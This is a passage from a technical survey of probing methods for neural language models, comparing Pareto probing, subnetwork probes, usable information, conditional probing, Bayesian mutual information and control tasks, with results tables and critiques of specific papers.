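with λ ranging from about 0.001 to 8, plus some runs without the penalty. A limit on the rank rules out some functions altogether, while the penalty only makes them expensive.

Neither measure applies directly to an MLP, so for MLPs they measured how well a probe can memorise. For each combination, they trained 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers (an MLP with none is a linear probe). They trained each MLP once on the real labels and once on shuffled ones, and used its accuracy on the shuffled training data as its complexity. In the *fully shuffled* version they also scrambled the words of the text, so that the network's input had no grammatical structure to help the probe memorise.

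Both versions resemble Hewitt and Liang's control task, but shuffling assigns labels token by token instead of once per word type, and accuracy is measured on the training data instead of new sentences.

Because of the first difference, the same MLP can count as simpler on a one-hot code than on BERT, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose "office" occurs four times in the training data, and its shuffled labels are noun, determiner, noun and verb. A one-hot code gives the probe the same vector each time, so the probe must predict the same label each time and gets at most two right. BERT gives it four different vectors, so a large enough MLP can learn all four labels.

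### A step that does not hold

Pimentel and colleagues connect the nuclear norm with description length by turning it into a prior over weight matrices, proportional to

exp(−(λ/2) × (nuclear norm of W)²)

They state that this is the matrix normal distribution, which here makes every weight an independent Gaussian. The proof replaces the squared nuclear norm with the trace of WᵀW, but that trace is the sum of the squared singular values, which is the squared Frobenius norm, not the squared nuclear norm.

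A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a nuclear norm of 7, whose square is 49, but the trace (the sum of the squared singular values) is 9 + 16 = 25. A matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 5 also has a trace of 25. The Gaussian prior therefore makes the two matrices equally probable, while the first is more complex by the nuclear norm (7 against 5). The squared nuclear norm equals the trace only when the matrix has at most one nonzero singular value.

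A Gaussian prior of this kind corresponds to ordinary weight decay, which doesn't favour low rank. The experiments also penalise the nuclear norm itself, not its square, so the matching prior would be proportional to exp(−λ × nuclear norm). The mistake is still in the revised version of the paper. It doesn't affect the experiments, which compute the nuclear norm directly, and the general link between a penalty and a prior still holds, though the prior isn't Gaussian.

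### Easy tasks and harder ones

The experiments covered three tasks in five languages from Universal Dependencies. Two were part-of-speech tagging and dependency labels, which the paper calls *dependency arc labelling*. In the hardest task, *dependency parsing*, the probe had to find each word's parent. For parsing, the researchers simplified a standard parser by removing its LSTM, so that the parser couldn't gather context for itself. These are the hypervolumes with shuffled-label complexity:

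| Language | Tagging: BERT | Tagging: fastText | Arc labels: BERT | Arc labels: fastText | Parsing: BERT | Parsing: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Basque | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Turkish | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Marathi | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

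On tagging, BERT and fastText are close, and fastText scores higher in Turkish and Marathi. On parsing, BERT leads by 0.10 or more in English, Finnish and Basque. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that easy tasks don't show how much more syntax contextual representations encode, and they call for harder ones. They describe tagging and arc labelling as "toyish", partly because simple probes did as well as complex ones on these tasks.

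The conclusion is reasonable for the larger treebanks, but the Marathi results don't support it, and the Marathi treebank is tiny. The argument is also partly circular, since it relies on BERT being better to criticize the tasks that don't show it. FastText may do nearly as well as BERT at tagging because tagging needs little context. The dictionary result is better evidence against the easy tasks, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about BERT. A lookup table alone gets 86% of English tags and 68% of English arc labels right.

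The parsing task is also close to the dependency edge task that Hewitt and Liang had used on ELMo, where MLPs beat the simpler probe too. The parser picks each word's parent separately, and the revised version adds that its answers need not form a tree.

Harder syntactic tasks do separate current models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) looked for sensitivity to grammaticality in 25 language models, using 67 datasets from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for Pythia-14m and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. The number of parameters was the best predictor of success. But larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a linear probe more weights, so the larger probes could account for part of this trend.

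### Probing by removing weights

All the probes so far add something to the network. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead look for a *subnetwork*, a copy of the network with some weights set to zero, that performs the task.

Each weight, or group of weights, gets a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. Gradient descent adjusts the masks but not the weights. The objective penalizes nonzero masks, so the search keeps only the parts of the network that help with the task. A small classification layer, which is also trained, turns the network's output into labels.

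They compared this probe with an MLP-1 probe on BERT and on two random versions of BERT, one that kept the trained word vectors and one with no trained weights. The scores are accuracy for tagging, labelled attachment (the share of words with the right parent and relation) for parsing, and F1 for named entities.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | Fully random |
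|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP-1 | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | MLP-1 | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe scored higher on trained BERT in every task, by ten points in parsing. Cao and colleagues also report that it scores lower on random networks, and so is worse at learning a task by itself. But in tagging it scored higher on both random networks. The differences in parsing were small, and the only large difference was for named entities on the fully random network.

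"Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks" measures a probe's complexity by the number of bits needed to transmit it. Each entry in the subnetwork probe's mask takes one bit. Each MLP weight takes between 1 and 32 bits, depending on its precision, and the paper plots both extremes. BERT has 72 weight matrices of 768 × 768 numbers, so a probe that can only keep or delete whole matrices takes 72 bits, while one that masks individual weights takes about 42 million. The subnetwork probe was already accurate at tagging and parsing with 72 bits, whereas the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every level of complexity, even when each MLP weight counted as a single bit.

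The 72 bits don't include the classification layer, which for tagging has a weight for each pairing of BERT's 768 output numbers with a tag, or about 13,000 weights for the 17 tags of Universal Dependencies. If all the masks stay on, the probe is an ordinary linear probe on BERT's last layer. The MLP has the same layer on top, but Cao and colleagues make the MLP simpler by first compressing the vector to fewer numbers, so the simplest MLPs may do worse than the classification layer alone. They don't report results for the plain linear probe, so it's unclear how much of the 72-bit result is due to pruning.

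Searching for a mask can also teach a network a new task. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers taught an image classifier new tasks by choosing which weights to keep, and similar work on language models. A subnetwork that tags words well may therefore be a tagger that the search built from BERT's weights and that BERT itself never runs. The location of the surviving weights is some evidence against this. In trained BERT, they were in the lowest layers for tagging, higher for dependencies and higher still for named entities, while in the network with random layers they were spread evenly.

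*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the method, with the same objective, to look for subnetworks in Transformers.

### Is any measure of complexity neutral?

Pimentel and colleagues write that the choice of complexity measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher finds. Their results for Finnish part-of-speech tagging show how much. Only the numbers within a row are comparable:

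| Complexity measure | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Rank | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

FastText is ahead by nuclear norm, BERT is ahead by rank, and they tie with shuffled labels. The representations in the last two columns both give each word type its own vector, so they contain the same information about the words in the training data. They differ only in that the random vectors stay fixed while the one-hot vectors train with the probe. One-hot is far ahead by nuclear norm and slightly behind with shuffled labels.

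The nuclear norm covers only the weight matrix. If every vector becomes ten times as long, a matrix with a tenth of the norm gives the same predictions. During training, one-hot vectors can grow, and they can also move so that all the nouns end up together, without adding to the norm. BERT's vectors can't do either, which probably explains part of the one-hot code's lead among simple probes. With shuffled labels, trainable vectors presumably make memorising easier and so count against the one-hot code.

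In the two-bit example, the two networks' representations, (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *c*), are recodings of each other, because *b* is the XOR of *a* and *c*, and *c* is the XOR of *a* and *b*. A measure that ignored every such recoding would score the two networks the same on every task, as mutual information does. A useful measure therefore has to ignore some recodings and penalize others. Rank ignores any invertible linear recoding, because the weight matrix can compensate for it without changing rank. The nuclear norm ignores only rotations and reflections, so its results depend on the scale of the vectors.

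Immer and colleagues reject the usual practice of not counting the complexity of linear probes, calling the association between linear probes and ease of extraction "spurious". Barez and colleagues still advise researchers to prefer simple probes where possible and to compare them with probes on random representations. A better argument for ignoring linear recodings may be that the network's next layer also begins by multiplying the vector by weight matrices.

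## Fifth view: ask what a limited reader can extract

Ignoring linear recodings makes sense if whatever reads the vector can undo them. That reason depends on the reader, and the fifth view holds that every claim about encoding does too. "The representation encodes part of speech" is then incomplete until a researcher names a class of predictors and measures how much information about the label the best of them can extract. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) surveys probing measures and likewise describes the later ones as making the reader explicit.

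### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues gave this idea its standard form in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from a class V of predictors. Each predictor takes a representation and returns a probability for every label, and it also has a fallback answer for when it receives no representation. The uncertainty that remains for the class is the lowest cross-entropy that any of its members can reach:

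H_V(T|R) = lowest average of log₂(1/f(t|r)) over all f in V

H_V(T) is the same quantity when the predictors see no representation. *Usable information*, also called V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, it is the number of bits the best linear probe can extract.

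The one condition on the class is that its predictors can ignore their input, which Xu and colleagues call *optional ignorance*. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero. The condition guarantees that access to the representation never makes the best prediction worse, so usable information is never negative.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that ordinary probing already estimates this quantity. Training searches the class V for its best member, and the cross-entropy on new data measures how well that member predicts. Whether the probe has learned the task itself then becomes a matter of degree, because every probe does some of the computation and V limits how much it can do.

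Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, because the target is the best probe in a stated class instead of the unknown true probabilities. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that tightens with more examples and less expressive classes, so the advantage fades when the class is very expressive. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses large language models as its predictors and has to assume that training has found the best one.

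### Computation can create usable information

In the two-bit example, the first network's representation holds the bits *a* and *b*, and the second network's holds *a* and *c*, where *c* is already the XOR of *a* and *b*. The usable information about XOR, in bits, depends on the class:

| Class of predictors | First network: (*a*, *b*) | Second network: (*a*, *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant predictions only | 0 | 0 |
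| Linear | 0 | 1 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 1 |
| All functions (mutual information) | 1 | 1 |

A layer that turned (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *c*) would raise the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit. The data processing inequality prevents mutual information from increasing in this way. Under the second view, the linear probe's estimate of zero was an error, but here it is the correct value for linear predictors.

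Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text. But the encrypted version is almost useless to realistic text classifiers, so decrypting it creates usable information. Hewitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to BERT. If a function gave every sentence its own arbitrary whole number, those numbers would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors have, but a tagger could do very little with them.

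Usable information, unlike mutual information, can also be asymmetric. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, so a realistic class of predictors may be able to predict the output from the input but not the input from the output.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often judge a representation by subtracting a baseline's score from its own. For part of speech, the baseline B is usually a context-free vector for the word. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can give a misleading answer when the two inputs hold different parts of the information. They propose *conditional probing*, which trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together. In terms of usable information, the difference between their cross-entropies is

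I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

The two probes have the same shape, since the first receives a vector of zeros in place of the representation.

Here is a case where the two methods disagree. Suppose that every word is a noun or a verb, each half of the time. Nine tokens in ten belong to words with one fixed tag, and one in ten belongs to an ambiguous word like "run", which is a noun as often as a verb. Suppose also that a network outputs a single number: 1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for an ambiguous word used as a verb, and 0 for every other word. A linear probe is left with these uncertainties:

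| What the probe receives | Bits of uncertainty left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| Word identity | 0.1 |
| The network's number | 0.9 |
| Both | 0 |

Subtracting the separate scores gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits, which suggests that the network is much worse than a list of words. Conditional probing gives 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits, so the network resolves all the uncertainty that remains once the word is known.

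The conditional figure is never lower than the figure from subtraction, at least for the best probes in the class. A probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline and do at least as well as one that receives only the representation.

The two methods give the same result for mutual information when every vector is distinct, as in the second view's calculation of gain. An unlimited reader could work out the word from the vector, so also giving it the word would add nothing. A linear reader may not be able to work out the word.

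### Part of speech in the deeper layers

Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes did well on ELMo's first layer partly because word identity was easy to read there. Conditional probing can test this because it gives every probe the word's context-free vector, so a layer doesn't score higher just for preserving word identity.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on English text to predict five properties, including a coarse set of 17 part-of-speech tags and a finer English set like the one in the earlier experiments. On the fine tags, subtracting the baseline gave ELMo's first layer 0.20 bits and its second layer 0.16, while conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. On the coarse tags, conditional probing narrowed the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Much of that lead therefore came from word identity. Selectivity had ranked the second layer higher, but these results don't support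 that ranking.

They also tested RoBERTa, a network of the same design as BERT, with twelve layers above its context-free word vectors. A probe on those word vectors alone left 0.336 bits of uncertainty about the coarse tags. The gains below follow from the cross-entropies that they report for each layer:

| Layer | Bits left: layer alone | Bits left: layer and word vector | Gain by subtraction | Conditional gain |
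|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| 11 | 0.154 | 0.111 | 0.182 | 0.225 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.220 |

Measured by subtraction, part-of-speech information peaks at layer 4 and drops by a fifth by layer 12. The conditional gain peaks at layer 8 and drops by less than 4%. The deeper layers evidently make the word's own contribution harder for a linear probe to read, while information derived from context stays accessible.

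The result holds mainly for part of speech. For dependency labels, the drop from layer 4 to layer 12 was still 0.089 bits with conditioning, compared with 0.119 without it. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

The smallest differences are also unreliable. For sentiment on ELMo's first layer, the conditional gain is 0.17 bits and the subtraction gives 0.18, although in theory the conditional gain cannot be the smaller of the two. Imperfect training or rounding must explain this, so the 0.01-bit gap between ELMo's layers on the fine tags may not be real.

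### How much was there to gain?

A conditional gain can also shrink because there is less in the data to extract. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small Transformers to pool several studies of the same effect. The right weight for each study depends on its reported sampling variance and on how much the true effects differ between studies. The network has to infer this second quantity from the reported effects.

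Garg used a linear probe to predict the logarithm of the studies' combined weight and measured its success by R², the share of the variance that it explains. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, R² is usable information up to a scale factor. On data with mostly sampling noise, the gain from adding the network's vectors to the reported variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The gain available from the complete input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and by Garg's calculation the network captured about 95% of what was available in both cases. The smaller gain therefore doesn't by itself show that the representation deteriorated.

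Garg also measured how well the input text alone predicts the targets of published language-model probes. For the locations of places in New York City, probes on two sizes of Llama-2 had reached an R² of 0.22 and 0.36, while letter sequences in the places' names gave 0.33. Those probes therefore show little about what the models have computed. For places across the United States and the world, the names also predicted a good deal, but the published probes recovered 63% to 77% of what the names left unexplained. These shares assume that the input fully determines the answer, and the true shares are higher if it doesn't.

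### A reader with limited data

Usable information limits the kinds of function that the reader can use, but it assumes that the reader has already found the best one. Pimentel and Cotterell drop that assumption. Their reader is a learner with a class of predictors, a prior over the weights, and a set d_N of N labelled examples from which it updates the prior by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian mutual information* is

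I(R→T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

where each H is the cross-entropy of the learner's predictions after N examples, averaged over the true distribution.

This quantity differs from ordinary mutual information in three ways:

- Data can add information. A learner with no labelled examples can't predict XOR from the two bits, and after enough examples it can.
- Processing can help. If the network supplies the XOR directly, the learner needs fewer examples.
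- Information can hurt. Pimentel and Cotterell describe a learner with a mistaken prior. With two categories, their example amounts to a fair coin flip and an unrelated hint that the learner expects to be right two times in three. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit without the hint and ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.08 bits, with it. The hint provides −0.08 bits.

Under some technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches the usable information of the learner's class as the data grows without limit. If the class contains the true probabilities, that limit equals ordinary mutual information. The three measures therefore differ in how much they restrict the reader.

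Pimentel and Cotterell tested part-of-speech tagging and dependency labeling in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used 50 training sets per task, ranging from a single example to the whole treebank, and probes with up to two hidden layers. They replaced the full Bayesian update with the single most probable set of weights, so they trained ordinary probes with weight decay, and their results are learning curves.

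With very few examples of dependency labels, the vectors from BERT and similar networks gave negative information, meaning that a probe given them did worse than one that only counted how often each label occurred. FastText's vectors helped even then. With the full English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was ahead. On English tagging, random word vectors gave much less information than fastText's at first but slowly approached them as the data grew. One would expect this, since both kinds of vector identify the word.

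Pimentel and Cotterell use these curves to dispute a conclusion of *Pareto Probing*, a paper of which Pimentel was the first author. *Pareto Probing* had called for harder tasks because tagging barely separated the representations. They reply that even tagging is hard when there are few examples. They also call it arbitrary to study only linearly encoded information, and they tie ease of extraction to the amount of data instead of the shape of the probe. Their approach is therefore close to the online code, but they prefer their own measure because it settles at a finite value as data accumulate. They say that surplus description length, like codelength, grows forever, but surplus description length does so only if the target loss equals the uncertainty that no predictor could remove.

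### Building the probe like the network

A researcher who wants to know about the network, rather than an outside predictor, could choose the class of probes based on the network's own architecture. Pimentel and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as the *architectural bottleneck principle*. Under this principle, a researcher measures how much information a component of the network could extract by using a probe with the same form as that component.

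They applied it to attention heads, the only components of a Transformer that see several words at once. Their *attentional probe* has two weight matrices, K and Q, like a real head. It scores each pair of words as

score(i, j) = (K*r*ᵢ) · (Q*r*ⱼ)

and a softmax turns the scores of word i with all the candidate words into weights that sum to one. The probe treats each weight as evidence that word j is the parent of word i. It multiplies the weights along the edges of a syntax tree and divides by the total over all possible trees, which gives the probability of that tree. Apart from this last step, the probe is a version of Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe, with KᵀQ as its single matrix.

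This probe recovered most of the estimated syntactic information from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (see the figures in the second view), but it did much worse on an untrained network of the same design.

Symmetric probes, which set K equal to Q and were often used in earlier work on syntax, extracted at most 23 bits from the English models, against 28 for the full attentional probe. A symmetric probe gives the same score to "office" being the parent of "the" as to "the" being the parent of "office", so it has trouble telling which word depends on which. A researcher who used one would have underestimated what an attention head could do.

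By the same principle, Alain and Bengio's argument for linear probes holds for a network's final layer, which has the same form as the probe, but not for the intermediate layers.

### What justifies the choice of reader?

The principle constrains the researcher less than it seems to, because a network has many components. Suppose a middle layer of a Transformer holds two bits, *a* and *b*. The linear maps at the start of the next attention head can't extract their XOR, but the small nonlinear network that follows in the same layer can. Both are parts of the model, so whether the network could use XOR here depends on which one the researcher chooses. If the researcher counts all the remaining layers as one component, the class becomes so expressive that the answer moves back towards ordinary mutual information.

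Recent work on larger models makes a similar choice in a simpler way. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how well Llama, Mistral and Gemma models use a passage that accompanies a question. Yuan and colleagues applied each model's own output layer to the vectors of its middle layers, a technique called the logit lens, and measured the resulting probability of the correct answer. In the Llama models, the middle layers generally scored higher than the last one. When they multiplied the vector of one well-chosen layer by five, Llama 2 7B's score on questions whose answers were in the passage rose from 54.3% to 75.0%. Evidently the middle layer held the answer in a form that later layers could use.

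The measurement departs from the definition because the class has only one predictor, so there is no best one to search for, and that predictor can't ignore its input. The middle layers also don't feed the output layer directly. A low score in an early layer may mean only that the layer arranges its vectors differently from the last one, a difference that a trained linear probe could correct.

Hewitt and colleagues leave more of the choice of class to the researcher, who must justify it with reasons from outside the theory. They name no correct class, and treat the chosen one as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. A linear class is then a good choice for someone who suspects that the network stores a property along a direction, and they can test that suspicion by measuring the size of I_V(R→T).

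Sometimes the intended use determines which predictors V should contain. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) lets V contain the predictors that someone intends to use. For a safety monitor, the right class is the kind of monitor that its designers can run in practice. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) similarly compares descriptions of people by how much each one helps a stated class of predictors predict those people's ratings. In such cases the choice of class is not arbitrary, but the result shows only how useful the representation is to those predictors, and the network may use it differently.

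Even when the class of predictors is well chosen, usable information describes only the best predictor in it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs two systems that have the same one bit of usable information for a shared class of predictors, although one classifies every case correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

Specifying a class of readers doesn't solve the problem of random labels either. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned much of their control task, so ELMo's first layer contains a good deal of linearly usable information about labels that they drew at random a year after ELMo appeared. By this definition, the layer partly encodes those labels for a linear reader.

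## Do control tasks separate the probe from the representation?

Hewitt and Liang attributed all of a probe's accuracy on random labels to the probe itself. If ELMo's vectors hold usable information about those labels, it is less clear how much of that accuracy comes from the probe and how much from the vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks in the 2020 paper that recommends using the most accurate probe available. They agree that probing needs a baseline but don't think random labels are a good one.

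### The case against random labels

They first object that control tasks remove ambiguity. A real tagger has to use the surrounding words to decide whether "run" is a noun or a verb. In a control task, "run" has the same label in every sentence, so the surrounding words don't matter. They say this makes the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language.

A control task can miss a probe that works out tags from context. Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes recovered neighbouring words from an untrained network's vectors and inferred the tags from those words. A probe could learn, for example, that a word after "the" is probably a noun, and so do part of the tagger's job itself. The control task doesn't test this ability, because neighbouring words don't help predict a word's random label. A probe could therefore do badly on the control task and count as selective, even if it had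 computed some of its tags from context.

Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the ideal solver for a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. If a word occurred in the training data, the table returns the label it had there. Otherwise it returns the most common label overall. Suppose that 5% of the test tokens are words that never occurred in training, and that the most common label covers 14% of tokens. The table is wrong only on unseen words whose label isn't the most common one:

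accuracy = 1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.14) = 0.957

A lookup table that stores one label per word scores 95.7% on the control task. On real part-of-speech tagging, the same table is the most-frequent-tag baseline, which gets about 90% right, so its selectivity would be about −6 points.

Hewitt and Liang could accept this calculation, since their measure is meant to reject a probe that only memorises. The two groups disagree about whether such a probe should be rejected. Pimentel and colleagues ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language includes having memorised a great deal, such as the meanings of its words.

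The answer depends on whether the network or the probe has done the memorising. What the network has memorised should appear as a pattern in its vectors, which a selective probe can still read. Selectivity penalises only the probe's ability to store facts, such as that "office" is a noun, so it is compatible with memorising being part of knowing a language. The objection is stronger for properties that are arbitrary for each word, because even a network that knew every answer might not arrange its vectors by any general rule.

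### The same findings read the other way

Hewitt and Liang supported selectivity with two findings about ELMo, and Pimentel and colleagues read both as arguments for stronger probes.

MLP probes mislabelled singular company names as plural more often than linear probes did, perhaps because they built a category that ELMo had never formed. Pimentel and colleagues reply that complex probes make fewer errors overall, so simple probes must misrepresent the network more often.

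That reply is about errors relative to the annotators' labels, but Hewitt and Liang were worried about errors about what the network represents. If ELMo doesn't distinguish the adjective "rental" from the noun, a probe that separates them correctly is more accurate but describes ELMo less faithfully. Nobody measured what ELMo does with these words, so the example is weak support for either side. The overall difference in tagging accuracy was also only a tenth of a point.

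The other finding was that, with an MLP probe, ELMo's second layer did no better on parts of speech than an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word-type vectors. With a linear probe, it did slightly better. Pimentel and colleagues mistakenly describe the comparison as the word-type vectors alone. They take the MLP's result as a reason to use an even more complex probe, and the linear probe's result as a sign only that the information is "perhaps more accessible" in ELMo.

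However, their own theorem implies that a perfect probe would find the same amount of information in both networks. A better probe would therefore bring the two scores closer together and reveal even less about what training had done. It was the linear probe that detected the greater accessibility, which is most of what Hewitt and Liang wanted to establish. On this point the two groups describe the same result in different words.

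### Can the probe's share be split off?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy that Pimentel and colleagues had called false, between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task. They rearranged the formula for the probe's cross-entropy to show both possibilities:

CE = H(T) − I(T;R) + D

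D is the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The label's entropy, H(T), is the same for every probe and representation, so a low cross-entropy can come from a large I(T;R) or a small D. They attribute the first to a rich representation and the second to a probe that has learned the task.

The earlier example of a hint about a noun or verb shows how far this goes. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the figures below are also in bits:

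| Representation and probe | I(T;R) | D | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint right 90% of the time, ideal probe | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Hint right 90% of the time, overconfident probe | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Hint right 82% of the time, ideal probe | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 |

The last two rows have the same cross-entropy for different reasons. Zhu and Rudzicz are right that the score alone can't distinguish them, which matters whenever someone compares two representations.

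But D can't be negative, so no probe can extract more information than the representation contains. A small D means only that the probe misses little of that information. Hewitt and Liang described a different danger, that a probe's score can overstate what the network encodes.

A probe can add computation of its own. In the two-bit example, the MLP probe's D is almost zero both on the network that had computed the XOR and on the one that hadn't, where the probe had to compute it. The formula has no term for the probe's computation, so D can't show whether the probe reads the representation or learns the task.

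Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that choosing probes by cross-entropy is insufficient, because the researcher really wants to minimise D. For a single representation, both rules choose the same probe, because H(T) and I(T;R) don't depend on the probe.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

More surprisingly, Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks (which replace the labels) and control functions (which reduce the vectors) are the same method, with the same errors apart from terms that don't matter.

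For the control task, they measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Write C for the random label. Applying the formula above to both tasks and subtracting gives

CE(control) − CE(real) = [H(C) − H(T)] − I(C;R) + I(T;R) + D(control) − D(real)

The first bracket is close to zero when the random labels follow the same distribution as the real ones. If the random label is also independent of the representation, I(C;R) is zero, which leaves I(T;R) plus the difference between the two probes' errors. Selectivity would then estimate the information in the representation, with much the same kind of error as the gain.

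Hewitt and Liang's random labels, however, are not independent of the representation. The word type fixes the label and, if every vector is distinct, the vector fixes the word type. The representation therefore determines C completely, I(C;R) equals H(C), and the formula becomes

CE(control) − CE(real) = −H(T|R) + D(control) − D(real)

The information in the representation has dropped out, except for the small uncertainty H(T|R).

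The eleven-language test shows roughly how large this difference is. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so I(T;R) is at least 3.38 bits. With perfect probes, Zhu and Rudzicz's version of selectivity would therefore be at least 3.38 bits, while the corrected version would lie between −0.23 and 0 bits.

With real probes, the two terms called error make up nearly all of the total. D(control) − D(real) measures how much further the probe is from perfect on the random labels than on the real ones, and so how much harder the random labels are to learn from these vectors. This difference is reasonable to measure and close to what Hewitt and Liang had in mind, but it measures ease of extraction, which the gain does not.

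The independence assumption would hold if every token had its own random label, but probes would then always score at chance on the control task. The other half of the proof has a similar problem, because its final step assumes that the control function's output carries no information about the tag. In the eleven-language test, the fastText vectors for English left only 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag.

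Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria experimentally. They trained MLP probes to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings. They ranked the settings by each criterion and measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. As baselines, they checked how well the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion agree with each other.

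| Language | Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (cross-entropy) | Control task: accuracy and cross-entropy | Control function: accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They conclude that the two criteria "highly agree". The correlations are on a par with the baselines, as they say, but the baselines are also very low. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.09 to 0.16 would mean that the two criteria rank two random settings in the same order about 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

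Scoring a control in accuracy rather than cross-entropy seems to change the ranking of probes about as much as using control tasks rather than control functions. The two criteria did agree that smaller probes were generally better, that a little weight decay helped, and that stopping too early hurt.

### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results already showed this, because their probes learned random labels more easily on an untrained network than on ELMo.

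In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested the assumption directly on GPT-2 while arguing for a different kind of probe. They keep GPT-2's weights fixed and learn a *prefix*, a sequence of up to 200 artificial tokens placed before the input. Given the prefix, the sentence and the word in question, GPT-2 predicts a special token that stands for the answer, without a separate classifier on top.

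They compared this prompting method with a linear probe and a two-layer MLP, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. Accuracy is in per cent and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Network | Method | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained | MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained | Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
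| Random | Prompting | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random | MLP | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Random | Linear | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Prompting is the least selective method on the trained network when measured by the control task. But it ranks best by the random-model baseline, because on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%).

Li, Cotterell and Sachan resolve the conflict in favour of the random-model baseline. They are right that control accuracy can't come from the probe alone, because all three methods got much worse at the control task when the network's weights were random.

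The random-model baseline is a poor test of prompting, however. A linear or MLP probe stays the same when the network underneath it changes. With prompting, GPT-2's own layers carry out the instructions in the prefix, so resetting the weights also destroys most of the probe. The score of 13.1% shows that a prefix can't steer an untrained network. It doesn't show that the prefix and the trained network together only read off a property, and their 74.5% on random labels suggests that they can learn quite a lot. The researchers note that a prefix works much like a small trainable module inserted into the network, and they leave open why prompting does so well on the trained network and so badly on the reset one.

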